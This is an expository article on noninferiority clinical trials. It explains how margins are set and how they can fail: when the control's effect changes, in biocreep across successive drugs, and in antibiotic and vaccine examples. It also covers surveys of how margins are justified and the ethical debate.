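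An effect can also appear to shrink when the drug works as well as before. Investigators often run a second trial only if the first succeeds, and a trial is more likely to succeed if chance has exaggerated the drug's effect. Duro and colleagues cite a calculation that if the first trial had an 80% chance of success, and the second ran only if the first succeeded, the first trial's estimate would be about 11% larger than the second's. This selection alone could explain a reduction of about the size they found.

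M1 is too large whether the drug's effect has shrunk or was overestimated from the start, but the remedy depends on which is true. Matching the new trial's patients and doses to those of the past trials might prevent a real change in the effect, though it would not correct an estimate that was always too high. The study's own data may also exaggerate effects, since it used only published results and 72% of its meta-analyses were statistically significant.

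An average reduction of 12% would not usually be enough to let useless drugs through. In the European agency's worked example, the fixed-margin method's larger standard error allowed for a fall of about 18%. But a company needs to know about its own control drug, and it can learn little about one drug from an average over 236 reviews.

Julious (2011), in *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting*, calls a fall over time in a treatment's effect relative to placebo "placebo creep". Duro and colleagues cite earlier studies that found rising placebo responses in several fields, including trials of antidepressants and blood pressure drugs. But a rising placebo response does not by itself break constancy. Suppose patients with depression used to improve by 8 points on a placebo and 11 on a drug. If they now improve by 10 and 13, the drug's effect is still 3 points, but if they improve by 10 and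 12, it has fallen to 2. The placebo response is the same in both cases, so a study that reports only that response can't show which one occurred.

### Constant on which measure?

A drug's effect can be constant on one measure and change greatly on another. The FDA gives four hypothetical studies in which the control always reduces the risk of treatment failure by a quarter. The last column, which is not in the FDA's table, compares the same patients' cure rates.

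| Failures on placebo | Failures on control | Risk ratio for failure | Absolute benefit (points) | Ratio of cures, control to placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 0.75 | 5 | 1.06 |
| 40% | 30% | 0.75 | 10 | 1.17 |
| 60% | 45% | 0.75 | 15 | 1.38 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.75 | 20 | 2.00 |

Suppose a company sets M1 at 20 points based on past trials like the one in the bottom row, but patients in the new trial are less ill, like those in the top row. An inert drug would have a failure rate of 20%, only 5 points above the control's, so it would have about an 80% chance of passing with 100 patients per group. Requiring the drug to preserve half of the control's effect would not solve the problem, because the resulting margin of 10 points is still twice the control's real benefit.

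Expressed as a ratio, M1 would have been 1/0.75, or 1.33. With a failure rate of 15% on the control, this margin allows a rate of up to 20% on the new drug, which equals the placebo rate, so the margin adjusts automatically to the healthier patients.

But a ratio works as a margin only if the ratio of failure rates stays constant across levels of risk. Suppose a drug always prevents 5 failures per hundred patients, whatever their risk. In patients with a 20% risk, the failure rate on the drug is 15%, and M1 is again 1.33. In sicker patients with a 40% risk, the rate on the drug is 35%, and the same margin would permit a rate of almost 47% on the new drug, well above the 40% rate on placebo. A constant ratio of failures also rules out a constant ratio of cures, as the last column of the table shows, so the company has to choose which outcome to count.

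The choice between an absolute margin and a ratio also affects how large the trial must be. White, Quartagno and colleagues (2025) warn in *Tackling control risk problems in non-inferiority trials* that a trial may be too small or impossible to interpret if the control group's event rate differs from what investigators expected. Suppose investigators expect 15% of patients to have an event on either drug, but the true rate is 5%. For a 90% chance of passing, a trial with a margin of 5 points needs about 1,070 patients per group at the expected rate but only 400 at the true rate. A trial with a ratio of 1.33 needs about 1,440 at the expected rate and 4,820 at the true rate. So if the control's effect is constant as a ratio, a lower event rate makes the absolute margin both too wide and easier to meet.

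The FDA suggests monitoring the overall event rate, without revealing the results for each group, and adjusting the trial's size if events are unexpectedly rare. The European Medicines Agency warns that such adjustments can substantially increase the risk of a false pass and advises against them unless special statistical methods control that risk.

For deaths, heart attacks and strokes, regulators have generally assumed that relative effects are constant, an assumption the FDA says is based on "both experience and expectation". Among noninferiority trials as a whole, however, the systematic review *Non-Inferiority Trials* found that 47.9% of those published in 2019 presented their primary outcomes in absolute terms, up from 41.8% in 2014.

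### How falling death rates changed the margin for clot-dissolving drugs

The reteplase margin of 1.05 percentage points relied on streptokinase having an absolute benefit of at least 2.1 points. But death rates in the placebo groups of the streptokinase trials were falling over time, so streptokinase would save fewer lives per hundred patients even if it still prevented the same proportion of deaths.

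Suppose 12% of heart attack patients died without treatment and streptokinase reduced the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, or about 22%. If better general care halved the death rate to 6%, the same relative effect would be a reduction of only 1.3 points. A drug that met the reteplase margin might then lose about 80% of streptokinase's benefit instead of half.

For later clot-dissolving drugs, the FDA therefore used ratios of death rates, which seemed more stable as general care improved. The margin for tenecteplase compared with alteplase was 0.89/0.78, or 1.14, and the trial's upper limit for this ratio was 1.104. If alteplase's risk ratio of 0.78 compared with placebo still held, tenecteplase's was at most 1.104 × 0.78 = 0.86. That is a reduction in deaths of at least 14%, or a little over 60% of alteplase's assumed 22%.

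A ratio of 1.14 permits 1.26 extra deaths per hundred patients if 9% die on the control, but 0.84 if 6% die. The ratio is stricter than the reteplase margin whenever the control group's death rate is below 7.5%. Using a ratio accounts for a lower death rate, but not for a change in the drug's relative effect. The FDA points out that the benefit of dissolving clots could also depend on how soon after symptoms start patients receive the drug and on whether they take other drugs that prevent clots.

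### A vaccine that protects less over time

A drug's average effect can change simply because the new trial lasts longer. In a hypothetical example from Fleming, Krause and colleagues (2021), *COVID-19 vaccine trials*, an established vaccine prevents 95% of cases over two months but 88% over six. Its placebo-controlled trial lasted two months, but the noninferiority trial of a new vaccine lasts six.

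The drop in the established vaccine's efficacy from 95% to 88% more than doubles the cases it fails to prevent, from 5% to 12% of the number expected without vaccination. If a new vaccine is only 30% effective, 70% of the expected cases still occur, which is about 5.8 times (70/12) as many as with the established vaccine. Investigators who assume that the established vaccine still allows only 5% of cases will calculate that the new one allows 5.8 × 5% = 29%, and will report its efficacy as 71% instead of 30%.

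Whether such a vaccine passes depends on the margin. With 175 cases in the two-month trial, the upper confidence bound of the established vaccine's hazard ratio compared with placebo would be 0.0855, so M1 would be 11.7 (1/0.0855). Preserving half of the effect on the logarithmic scale gives an M2 of 3.42. In the six-month trial, a completely ineffective vaccine would have about 8.3 times as many cases as the established one (1/0.12). In a large enough trial, it would pass with M1 but fail with M2. The 30% effective vaccine would also fail with M2.

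Fleming and colleagues propose a more lenient margin for when the world urgently needs more vaccines. Under it, a new vaccine must be similar to one that only just meets the minimum standard of the World Health Organization and the FDA. With the two-month data, this margin is 9.8, so the ineffective vaccine could pass a six-month trial. To prevent this, investigators need to know how well the established vaccine protects people over the full six months. Fleming and colleagues make that a condition of running longer trials, which need fewer participants because more people become infected. They also suggest that experts might agree to cap the margin at three or four times as many cases, whatever the calculation gives.

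### Allowing for a weaker control

One remedy is to discount M1, which means reducing it to allow for doubt about constancy. The FDA objects to "automatic" discounts, such as always taking half. It wants companies to identify a specific concern and use data to estimate how much it matters, for example by comparing the control's effect in different groups of patients. A discount of half would be too strict for a drug whose effect has remained stable, and too small for the absolute benefit that fell from 20 points to 5.

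The FDA also lets companies consider reasons for a smaller discount, including pharmacological similarity between the new drug and the control. Similarity makes it more likely that the new drug works if the control does, but it is poor evidence that the control still works. If bacteria have become resistant to an old antibiotic, a close chemical relative may fail too, and the two would look equally effective in the trial.

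Under the European draft, a company must discuss plausible violations of the constancy assumption in the trial's protocol and justify its margin or preserved fraction in light of them. If it expects a difference from the past trials, it must use a stricter margin. After the trial, it must compare the control group with those in the past trials, including how much patients' responses varied, how many patients departed from the protocol and how much data is missing. *Study design approaches for future active-controlled HIV prevention trials* also recommends explicitly allowing for assumptions that may fail and setting the criteria for success in advance.

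Planning prevents a company from dismissing awkward differences after seeing the results, but it doesn't determine how large a difference is too large. The European agency says the original margin may no longer be appropriate if the control performs differently than expected. The FDA acknowledges that the necessary discount may be unknown until the trial ends. So a company can meet its planned margin and still fail to convince a regulator.

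If investigators know which patients benefit most, they can adjust for a different mix in the new trial. Suppose a control drug raises the cure rate by 14 points in men and 8 in women. If women made up 25% of patients in the past trials, the average effect was 0.75 × 14 + 0.25 × 8 = 12.5 points. If women make up 60% of the new trial, the expected effect is 0.4 × 14 + 0.6 × 8 = 10.4 points.

The adjustment lowers M1 more than these averages suggest, because it gives more weight to the group for which the past trials provide less information. If the original average had a standard error of 1.5 points, the adjusted average has a standard error of about 1.9, and M1 falls from 9.6 points to 6.6. The FDA calls this covariate adjustment and requires companies to specify the characteristics and the method before the trial. Even a planned adjustment can correct only for characteristics that the past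 trials recorded, and it cannot account for a background treatment that none of the past patients took.

A company can instead use only the more recent trials. The European draft says this may be appropriate when event rates have fallen, and Duro and colleagues also suggest it. However, using fewer trials widens the confidence interval and gives the company more freedom to choose favourable ones. For aspirin and deaths after a heart attack, the most recent trials would give no margin.

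Requiring the new drug to preserve a larger fraction of the control's effect also protects against a weaker control, without anyone having to predict what will go wrong. The European agency wants this fraction to be large enough to cover plausible violations, so the company still has to judge how far the effect could fall. The stricter requirement also means the trial needs many more patients, and if the control still works as well as it did, the extra strictness only causes some useful drugs to be rejected.

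A three-arm trial can show whether the new drug works without relying on the constancy assumption, because investigators can compare the drug directly with a placebo. They can also compare the control with the placebo, but a small placebo group may not show clearly whether the control's effect has changed. Suppose the control cures 80% of 200 patients and the placebo cures 60% of 50. The control's estimated effect is 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 35, so the true effect could be much smaller than in the past. Narrowing the interval to 5 points on either side of the estimate would take about 615 patients in each of the two groups.

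The European agency considers the three-arm trial the best design scientifically. Investigators can limit the harm to the placebo group by switching those patients to an active treatment later in the trial, but this helps little when the outcome is death or a disabling stroke, which a patient may suffer before the switch.

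## Do successive noninferior drugs become less effective?

A drug that passes a noninferiority trial may later serve as the active control for a newer drug. If each new drug is slightly worse than the one before, the losses add up, and eventually a drug that works no better than a placebo could pass. Statisticians call this biocreep. It can happen even if no drug loses effectiveness over time, because each new drug is compared with a weaker control.

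D'Agostino, Massaro and Sullivan's *Non-Inferiority Trials: Design Concepts and Issues* (2003) contains an early definition of "biocreep", but the word is at least a year older. Shlaes and Moellering wrote in *The United States Food and Drug Administration and the End of Antibiotics* (2002) that the FDA was worried about "something called biocreep". The concern may go back to at least 1992. According to *New Drug Approval* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for the US Congress, FDA guidance from that year told companies to consult the agency about their active controls to avoid biocreep. GAO paraphrases this guidance, so the word itself may not appear in it.

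The early argument was about antibiotics. Since 1992 the FDA had allowed a margin of 10 percentage points when cure rates were above 90%, 15 points when they were between 80% and 90%, and 20 points when they were below 80%. By 2002 it wanted a 10-point margin routinely. If two drugs each cure 70% of patients, cutting the margin from 15 points to 10 raises the number of patients needed from about 400 to about 900, according to D'Agostino and colleagues.

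Shlaes and Moellering doubted that biocreep was more than a theoretical concern in serious infections, because companies had tested the newest antibiotics against older, standard ones. They calculated that a drug 10 points worse than its control would pass two trials with a 15-point margin only 2% of the time. That figure is about right if each trial has an 80% chance of passing a drug equal to the control.

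### How likely is a chain of failures?

Suppose a drug cures 12 percentage points more patients than a placebo, and each successor is truly 3 points worse than the last. The successors' effects are then 9, 6, 3 and 0 points, so the fourth does nothing. Suppose also that regulators reuse a margin of 6 points throughout, and that each trial has a 90% chance of success if the two drugs are equal. The standard error is then 6/3.24, or 1.85 points. If δ is the new drug's true shortfall, its chance of passing is

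Φ((M − δ)/SE − 1.96)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For a shortfall of 3 points, this gives 37%. The chance of four passes in a row is 0.37⁴, or about 2%.

The result is sensitive to the conditions, as the table shows.

| Conditions | Chance of a pass in each generation | Chance that a useless drug is approved |
|---|---|---|
| One new drug per generation, one trial each | 37% | 2% |
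| Each drug must pass two trials | 13% | 0.03% |
| Three new drugs per generation, any of which can become the next control | 75% | 31% |
| Trials four times as large | 90% | 66% |
| The first drug's effect has fallen to 6 points | 37% | 13% |

In the last row, the constancy assumption has failed, and the second successor is already useless. Larger trials make the problem worse because a loss of 3 points is within the margin, so enrolling more patients makes the drug more certain to pass. The problem comes from reusing the 6-point margin. By the fourth trial, the control's whole effect (M1) is 3 points, so the margin is twice M1. If regulators knew each control's true effect and always set the margin at half of it, the original 2% would fall to about three in a million.

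This loss of effectiveness goes unrecognized, and the trials understate it. In this example, a drug passes only if its observed shortfall is below 2.4 points. Among drugs that pass, the observed shortfall averages 1.1 points, although the true shortfall is 3. Subtracting the four observed shortfalls from the original 12 points would give the fourth drug an estimated effect of about 7.6 points, when it actually has none. Publication bias makes this overestimate worse.

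Inferior drugs are also more likely to pass poorly run trials. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, but investigators still analyse them in their original groups, the chance that an inferior drug passes can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

### What simulations show

The calculation above assumes that every new drug is worse than the last, but some are better and can raise the standard again. *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) allowed for this by simulating chains of 11 trials. The first trial compared a drug with a placebo, and patients on placebo had events at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the drug. Each of the other ten tested a new drug against an active control, using the synthesis method and requiring the drug to preserve half of the control's effect.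 A new drug replaced the control if it passed and its estimated effect over placebo was larger than the control's.

They drew the new drugs' true effects from nine different distributions. In some, the average new drug was as good as the first. In the most pessimistic, the event rate on placebo was only 1.17 times the rate on the average new drug. They ran 1,000 chains for each set of conditions and counted how many led to the approval of an "ineffective" drug, for which this ratio was 1.10 or less, or a "harmful" one, for which it was below 1.

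They also varied the constancy assumption by supposing the drugs worked in only some patients. The proportion of these patients stayed the same, varied at random from trial to trial, or fell steadily from 95% to 45%. The table gives the highest rate across the nine distributions.

| Patients who can benefit | Ineffective drug approved, 100 events per trial | Ineffective drug approved, 500 events per trial | Harmful drug approved, 100 events per trial |
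|---|---|---|---|
| Constant proportion | 6.0% of chains | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Random variation | 13.3% | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| Steady fall | 16.3% | 10.2% | 4.9% |

These are percentages of chains, and the share of approved drugs that were ineffective was much lower. In one typical case with a steady fall, 1.9% of chains produced an ineffective drug, but only 0.32% of approved drugs were ineffective. Everson-Stewart and Emerson concluded that biocreep is rare unless the constancy assumption fails.

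That conclusion depends on where new drugs come from. In most of the simulations, the quality of new drugs did not depend on the current control. But companies often modify an existing drug, perhaps to reduce its side effects, and may lose a little efficacy each time. Everson-Stewart and Emerson also ran a simulation in which new drugs were, on average, slightly less effective than the current control and varied little from one another. The proportion of patients who could benefit also fell steadily. An ineffective drug was approved in 23% of chains, but in none when the same average loss was measured from the first drug instead. The simulation that measured the loss from the current control is the closest to what people usually mean by biocreep, but they did not report it for a case where constancy holds.

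Chains that led to the approval of an ineffective drug tended to start with a larger overestimate of the first drug's effect, which makes every later margin too wide. In the typical case with a steady fall, the first trial's estimate of the ratio of event rates averaged about 1.93 in these chains and 1.74 in the rest. Both figures are well above the true 1.5, as one would expect if a chain could begin only with a statistically significant result.

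*A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015) concludes, less reassuringly, that the risk may be great even when constancy holds. The two studies differ mainly in what they count as a failure. The later one counts any approved drug that keeps too little of the control's effect, even if it is better than a placebo. This standard is more relevant for pneumonia, where a weaker antibiotic can lead to deaths.

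### Has it happened?

None of the empirical studies described here found a real chain of drugs that lost its efficacy. They were poorly suited to finding one, because most examined single comparisons and very few modern noninferiority trials include a placebo.

Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, searched a US government register for noninferiority trials carried out between 2000 and 2007. They found 113 trials, of which 83 met their criteria and 74 were complete. They obtained results for 63. To their surprise, the average effect favoured the new treatments. They concluded that a decline was not imminent "at least on average", but warned that some of the approved treatments could still be worse than their controls.

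The advantage was small, and Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, described their group's estimate of the average true effect as close to zero. They cited a similar finding by Soonawala and colleagues from 170 trials published between 1991 and 2008. If new treatments are on average as good as their controls, a steady loss of 3 points per generation can't be typical. It could still occur in one field while treatments in another improve, and an average over all of medicine would not show it.

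Gladstone and Vach also asked how well existing margins screen out inferior treatments. They simulated 174 real trials 10,000 times each, using each trial's margin and size and varying the share of new treatments assumed to be truly worse than the control. If half of the new treatments were worse, about 36% of those that passed were worse. If 69% were worse, 52% of those that passed were also worse, and the figure for the median trial was 56%. Among trials with death as the main outcome, the median was 41%.

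These are simulated risks, and the 69% is an assumption. Their own evidence on average effects fits the 50% assumption better. The figures also don't measure how much worse the treatments were, so a loss of a tenth of a point counts the same as a loss of 5 points. Their proposed remedy, an additional margin called M3, has the same weakness. It keeps the share of inferior treatments below 50% among those that pass, even if 69% were inferior to begin with. For survival trials, M3 is more lenient than the margins investigators already use.

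GAO looked for biocreep in the FDA's approvals. Between fiscal years 2002 and 2009, companies submitted 175 applications for new kinds of drug that met GAO's criteria, and the FDA approved 18 of them on the basis of noninferiority trials. Some of the control drugs in those trials had been approved after comparison with another active drug, so short chains existed. However, the FDA had reviewed nearly all the controls and found them appropriate. Officials also said they would normally expect later trials to keep using the old control unless the newer drug had proved superior.

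FDA Law Blog's *GAO Issues Report on Non-Inferiority Studies* (2010) said in its headline that GAO had found no evidence of biocreep. That finding is only weakly reassuring, because GAO explained that nobody can determine whether biocreep has occurred without a placebo group. The report's stronger evidence against biocreep is that companies seldom had reason to replace the control with the latest drug.

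Medical devices may be more prone to this decline than drugs. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, found that comparisons of coronary stents or heart valves from different manufacturers often had relative margins above 1.5. If three successive stents each allowed 1.5 times as many events as the one before, the last would allow about 3.4 times as many as the original. The review also describes a loss in a single step. Dissolving scaffolds, which were supposed to cause fewer late clots than ordinary stents, passed noninferiority trials on early clotting complications, but the hoped-for benefits did not appear, and some results were worse than with ordinary stents.

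### Keeping the standard fixed

D'Agostino and colleagues thought the problem could easily be solved by always using the best available drug as the control. Suppose every successor to the 12-point drug in the example were tested against that original drug with a margin of 6 points. The first successor would still pass 37% of the time, but the second, now 6 points worse than its control, would pass only 2.5%. The useless fourth drug would have less than one chance in a million of passing.

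It is hard to know which drug is best. Investigators may never have compared the candidates directly, and the one with the highest estimated effect may rank first only by chance. When Everson-Stewart and Emerson always chose the control with the highest estimated effect, they found about as many approvals of ineffective drugs as when they chose the control that made such approvals most likely. The original drug may also fall out of use or lose some of its effect.

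If investigators show that eight weeks of a treatment is noninferior to ten, then that six is noninferior to eight, and so on, efficacy may erode at each step. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* recommends avoiding this chain by testing all the durations in one trial, so that each is compared with the same standard.

Another remedy is to tie every margin to the original placebo-controlled evidence. Suppose the first successor, B, scored 1 point worse than the original drug in its trial, with an upper confidence bound of 4.6 points. If no drug may lose more than 6 points in total, the next drug, C, may lose only the remaining 1.4 points compared with B. A trial with that margin would need about 19 times as many patients as one with a margin of 6. Comparing C with the original drug would be far cheaper, so this rule usually leads researchers back to a control that has beaten a placebo.

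Investigators must also carry forward the uncertainty from each earlier trial. When Everson-Stewart and Emerson treated the control's estimated effect as exact, the worst conditions produced an ineffective drug in 48% of chains and a harmful one in 36%.

These ideas now apply to migraine prevention. Several new drugs block CGRP, a molecule involved in migraine, and in 2024 the American Headache Society endorsed them as a first choice for prevention. In *A victim of its own progress*, Lev, Borovoi and colleagues (2026) argue that it is no longer ethical to give patients with frequent migraine a placebo for 12 to 24 weeks. If companies compare new drugs with existing ones instead, biocreep becomes a risk, because the CGRP drugs have similar but not identical efficacy. Lev and colleagues therefore want margins based at least partly on placebo-controlled trials of the control drug, not just on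 its estimated effect in an earlier comparison with another drug.

This should work well against biocreep for now, since companies can choose a control that has beaten a placebo directly. It helps less with assay sensitivity, which is a concern in migraine because responses to placebo are large and vary between regions and types of patient. There is also no agreed margin. Estimates of the smallest reduction that matters to patients are commonly 1.5 to 2 migraine days a month. If a control prevented 2 days a month more than a placebo, a margin of 1.5 would let a new drug lose three quarters of that benefit.

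For these reasons Lev and colleagues also support three-arm trials with a short placebo period and early access to other treatment for patients who do badly. A four-week placebo group would expose patients to much less harm than a 24-week one, but it would show only whether the drugs work in the first month.

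## How well margins are justified in practice

Margins derived from placebo-controlled trials, which Lev and colleagues want for migraine, are uncommon across medicine. Nearly every published noninferiority trial states its margin, but only about half explain it, and most of the explanations do not mention how well the control works.

In *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials*, Wangge, Klungel and colleagues (2010) examined 232 drug trials from a random sample of articles listed in PubMed in February 2009. Investigators stated the margin in 97.8% of the trials and said how they had chosen it in 45.7%. In 51 of the 106 trials that gave a method, they relied on their own assumption. They took the margin from other publications in 20 trials and from guidelines in 18. They calculated it from past results in only 17 trials, or 7.3% of the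 full sample. Investigators called the margin clinically acceptable in 95 trials, but they reported that a panel of clinical experts had checked it in only three.

Three newer surveys allow a comparison. *Non-Inferiority Trials* covers drugs, devices and surgery, and compares trials published in 2014 and 2019. *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Reinaud, Mavoungou and colleagues, 2025) follows trials from the American public register to journal publication. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* (Totton, Julious and colleagues, 2024) covers trials funded by British public bodies.

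| Survey | Trials | State the margin | Explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wangge and colleagues | 232, listed by February 2009 | 97.8% | 45.7% |
| *Non-Inferiority Trials* | 316, published in 2014 | 94.3% | 36.7% |
| *Non-Inferiority Trials* | 507, published in 2019 | 95.1% | 56.8% |
| Reinaud and colleagues | 208, completed 2010–2015 and later published | 94.2% | 41.3% |
| Totton and colleagues | 114, found in January 2022 | 89% | 54% |

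The last column does not show a clear trend, because the surveys counted different things as an explanation. The British figure is probably too low, because Totton and colleagues had too little documentation to judge 28 of their trials. Of the other 86, 72% had a justification.

The rise from 36.7% to 56.8% is better evidence of improvement, since the same reviewers judged both years. Almost all of it came from trials that cited patients' values. The number of these trials grew from 1 in 2014 to 105 in 2019, a jump so large that it may partly reflect how the reviewers classified what they read. Meanwhile, the share of trials that reported how much of the control's effect the margin would preserve rose only from 3.2% to 5.1%. For the remaining trials, readers would have to look up the control's effect to check whether the margin was smaller than M1.

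Margins are somewhat better justified in trials meant for regulators. *Clinical Equivalence and Non-Inferiority* (Mahon, Chambers and Taylor, 2020), a draft report for the body that advises England's health service on which treatments to fund, describes a survey by Althunian of 273 articles published between 1966 and 2015. The survey included only blinded drug trials, the kind most likely to influence approval. Investigators used historical evidence to set the margin in 17.2% of them. The preserved fractions ranged from 0% to 85%, with a median of 50%, the FDA's usual figure.

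### What investigators use instead

Of the 62 British trials that justified their margins, 49 gave clinical reasons. Investigators had consulted doctors in 30 trials and patients in 20, which is more than the European Medicines Agency's guidance strictly asks for. But only 10 of the 62 considered whether a treatment that met the margin would beat a placebo. Many of these trials tested surgery or ways of organising care, for which there may be no placebo-controlled evidence. A strict clinical margin might also be well below M1, but investigators who had not calculated M1 could not know that.

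Another 13 trials justified the margin by citing earlier noninferiority trials. This repeats any mistake in the earlier margin and can lead to biocreep if the control has changed since.

Some of the margins also look too wide. When outcomes were scores or measurements, the median margin in the British trials was 0.35 standard deviations. According to Totton and colleagues, investigators typically hoped to find a benefit of the same size in superiority trials funded by a major British public programme. So in about half of these noninferiority trials, patients could lose as much as other investigators would have considered worth gaining. This problem does not arise for outcomes such as cure or death, where the median margin was 8 percentage points and the typical target in the superiority trials was 20.

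Cost probably explains some wide margins. Mahon and colleagues cite a review of trials in children, who are hard to recruit, that found smaller trials tended to have wider margins. A wider margin requires fewer patients, so this pattern would appear even if every margin had a good clinical justification. But together with the number of trials that offer no justification, it suggests that investigators often choose a margin to fit the trial they can afford, which the European agency calls bad practice.

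Using a less demanding confidence interval has a similar effect to widening the margin. A quarter of the British trials planned for a 5% risk of passing a drug that is worse than the control by the full margin, instead of the usual 2.5%. In a trial with a margin of 10 points and a 90% chance of passing a drug equal to the control, accepting the higher risk is like widening the margin to about 11 points.

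### Whether the margin came first

A margin protects patients only if investigators choose it before they see the results. *Non-Inferiority Trials* classified 94.5% of the 2019 trials as meeting this condition. Outsiders can rarely confirm this from the public register. Reinaud and colleagues found that investigators had entered the margin at registration in only 8 of 266 trials completed between 2010 and 2015 (3.0%). In 20 others, the margin first appeared after investigators had finished collecting data on the main outcome. Among 327 trials first posted in 2022 and 2023, the share with a margin entered at registration was 9.2%, and only six of those trials included a justification for the margin.

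The limited evidence does not suggest that investigators often change the margin before publication. Reinaud and colleagues could compare the registered and published margins in only five trials, and they matched in all five. They cite an earlier study that found a 9% discrepancy between the margins in protocols sent to ethics committees and those in the published articles. They recommend that registers reject noninferiority trials that don't state a margin.

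A margin fixed in advance is useful only if investigators apply it. *The evolving role of placebo in non-inferiority trials* describes a 2021 comparison of the heart drug bisoprolol with a placebo. The margin was a difference of about −1.38 on the trial's measure, and the investigators concluded that bisoprolol was noninferior even though the confidence interval extended past the margin to −1.67. The interval is not symmetrical around the estimate, so it may contain a typing error. Investigators plotted the interval against the margin in fewer than a quarter of the studies in that review, although such a plot would have made this kind of problem obvious.

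### How antibiotic margins changed

Antibiotics have had official margins for longer than most drugs. Under the FDA's 1992 scale, the margin depended on the cure rate. The table shows the margin allowed at each cure rate and how many patients a trial needs for a 90% chance of success if the two drugs are equally effective.

| Cure rate on the control | 1992 margin (points) | Lowest cure rate allowed | Patients per group | Patients per group with a 10-point margin |
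|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 85% | 100 | 100 |
| 85% | 15 | 70% | 120 | 270 |
| 75% | 20 | 55% | 100 | 390 |

The FDA's scale kept trials at roughly the same size, whatever the agency's reasons for it, but did not account for how many patients would have recovered without treatment. A low cure rate may mean that the disease is hard to treat and the antibiotic adds little. In that case, the scale allowed the widest margin where the control antibiotic had the smallest effect. European guidance from 1997 also allowed margins of 10 to 20 percentage points, and investigators followed these conventions. Wangge and colleagues found margins in that range in 42 of 53 trials of drugs against infections.

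The weakness of this approach became a public issue with telithromycin, an antibiotic for pneumonia, sinusitis and flare-ups of chronic bronchitis. The FDA approved it in 2004, relying largely on noninferiority trials. In 2006, doctors reported cases of severe liver damage. For sinusitis and bronchitis, it was hard to judge whether the drug's benefits justified that risk, because many patients recover without an antibiotic. A trial that found telithromycin similar to another antibiotic could not show that either had helped. In February 2007, the FDA withdrew its approval for those two uses but kept it for pneumonia, where the benefit of antibiotics is much clearer.

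GAO's 2010 review could not determine whether approvals based on noninferiority trials had let efficacy decline, because the trials had no placebo groups. The FDA published separate guidance on antibiotic trials that year, then replaced it with its general noninferiority guidance in 2016. To justify the margin for pneumonia trials, the FDA used hospital records from before and just after the first antibiotics were introduced.

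### The pneumonia margin

The FDA could not derive a proper M1 from those records, so it used a looser argument to justify its margin of about 10 percentage points for deaths. It did not apply the usual 50% convention to the records, but doing so anyway is one way to test the margin.

| Comparison with untreated patients | Lower bound of benefit (points) | Half of that bound | Benefit left after a loss of 10 points |
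|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfonamides, 1943 | 21 | 10.5 | 52% |
| Sulfonamides, 1951 | 15 | 7.5 | 33% |
| Penicillins and tetracyclines, 1951 | 22 | 11 | 55% |
| Antibiotics, 1964 | 41 | 20.5 | 76% |

A margin of 10 points meets the convention in three of the four comparisons, including the one with penicillins and tetracyclines. It fails only in one of the comparisons with sulfonamides, an older and weaker class of drug. A 10-point margin is therefore defensible for showing that a new antibiotic works, provided that untreated pneumonia is still about as deadly as it used to be. The FDA considers it reasonable to assume that death rates would still be much higher without treatment. The FDA also has to assume that the old results apply to the other bacteria now known to cause pneumonia.

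The 10-point margin is much harder to defend as a clinically acceptable loss. In the 1951 study, 5% of patients on penicillins or tetracyclines died. If the death rate on the control drug in a new trial is also 5%, a margin of 10 points allows a death rate of almost 15% on the new drug. A new antibiotic could pass with a confidence interval from 1 to 9 extra deaths per hundred patients, and few doctors would then prescribe it in place of the old one. Trial size is not a good justification either. With a 5% death rate, a 10-point margin needs about 100 patients per group, and a 5-point margin about 400. The FDA calls 10 points appropriate "based on clinical judgment" but does not say how it reached that judgment.

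Investigators can also measure whether symptoms improve. For this endpoint, the FDA used the historical data to choose both the margin and the day for comparing the two groups. If investigators wait too long, most surviving untreated patients will also have recovered, and the antibiotic's advantage will have shrunk. A margin that is safe on one day may therefore exceed M1 a week or two later.

Whether the FDA's usual antibiotic margins of 10 to 15 percentage points make sense depends on how much the antibiotic improves on no treatment. If it cures 80% of patients and only 20% would recover untreated, both margins are far below its 60-point effect, and a trial using even the stricter margin needs only a few hundred patients per group. But if 70% would recover untreated, a 10-point margin equals the whole effect and a 15-point margin exceeds it.

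### Are noninferiority trials unethical?

Garattini and Bertelé made the most sweeping criticism of noninferiority trials in a 2007 *Lancet* paper titled "Non-inferiority trials are unethical because they disregard patients' interests". According to Wangge and colleagues, critics argue that these trials benefit only the drug industry, by letting drugs with no additional efficacy onto the market.

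A patient who joins a superiority trial accepts the risks of an untested drug because it might be better than the alternative. In a noninferiority trial, an effective treatment already exists, and the investigators will call the new drug a success even if it may be somewhat worse. In an honest consent form for a pneumonia trial with a 10-point margin, they would have to explain that the drug could pass while causing up to 10 more deaths per hundred patients. It is hard to see why anyone would sign it unless the drug offered some other benefit.

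Investigators often don't show that a new drug has another benefit that would justify accepting some loss of efficacy. They named an additional advantage in only 53% of the trials that Wangge and colleagues examined. They usually presented evidence when the advantage was better safety, but did so in only 6 of 19 trials when it was an easier way of taking the drug. *Non-Inferiority Trials* reports that the share of trials offering no such benefit fell from 19.3% in 2014 to 6.9% in 2019. In one group of British trials, almost all the investigators described a benefit, but only about 30% planned to enrol enough patients to test for it.

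According to Wangge and colleagues, Jones and colleagues reply that a drug with no direct advantage can still be useful as an alternative or second-line treatment. Patients who cannot tolerate the first drug, or whose infection resists it, need another treatment. This is a good argument for having several drugs, but a trial in patients who do well on the first drug may not show whether the second helps patients who don't.

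A better reply is that patients care about more than efficacy. Many of the British cancer trials tested less intensive treatment, which nobody would expect to cure more people. Requiring it to cure more would keep patients on harsher treatment than they need. In other trials, particularly of antibiotics, the aim was to limit resistance. The objection still partly applies to these trials, because the patient takes the risk and other people get most of the benefit. Totton and colleagues classed the main benefit as going to patients in 61% of trials, to the health service in 25% and to public health in 10%.

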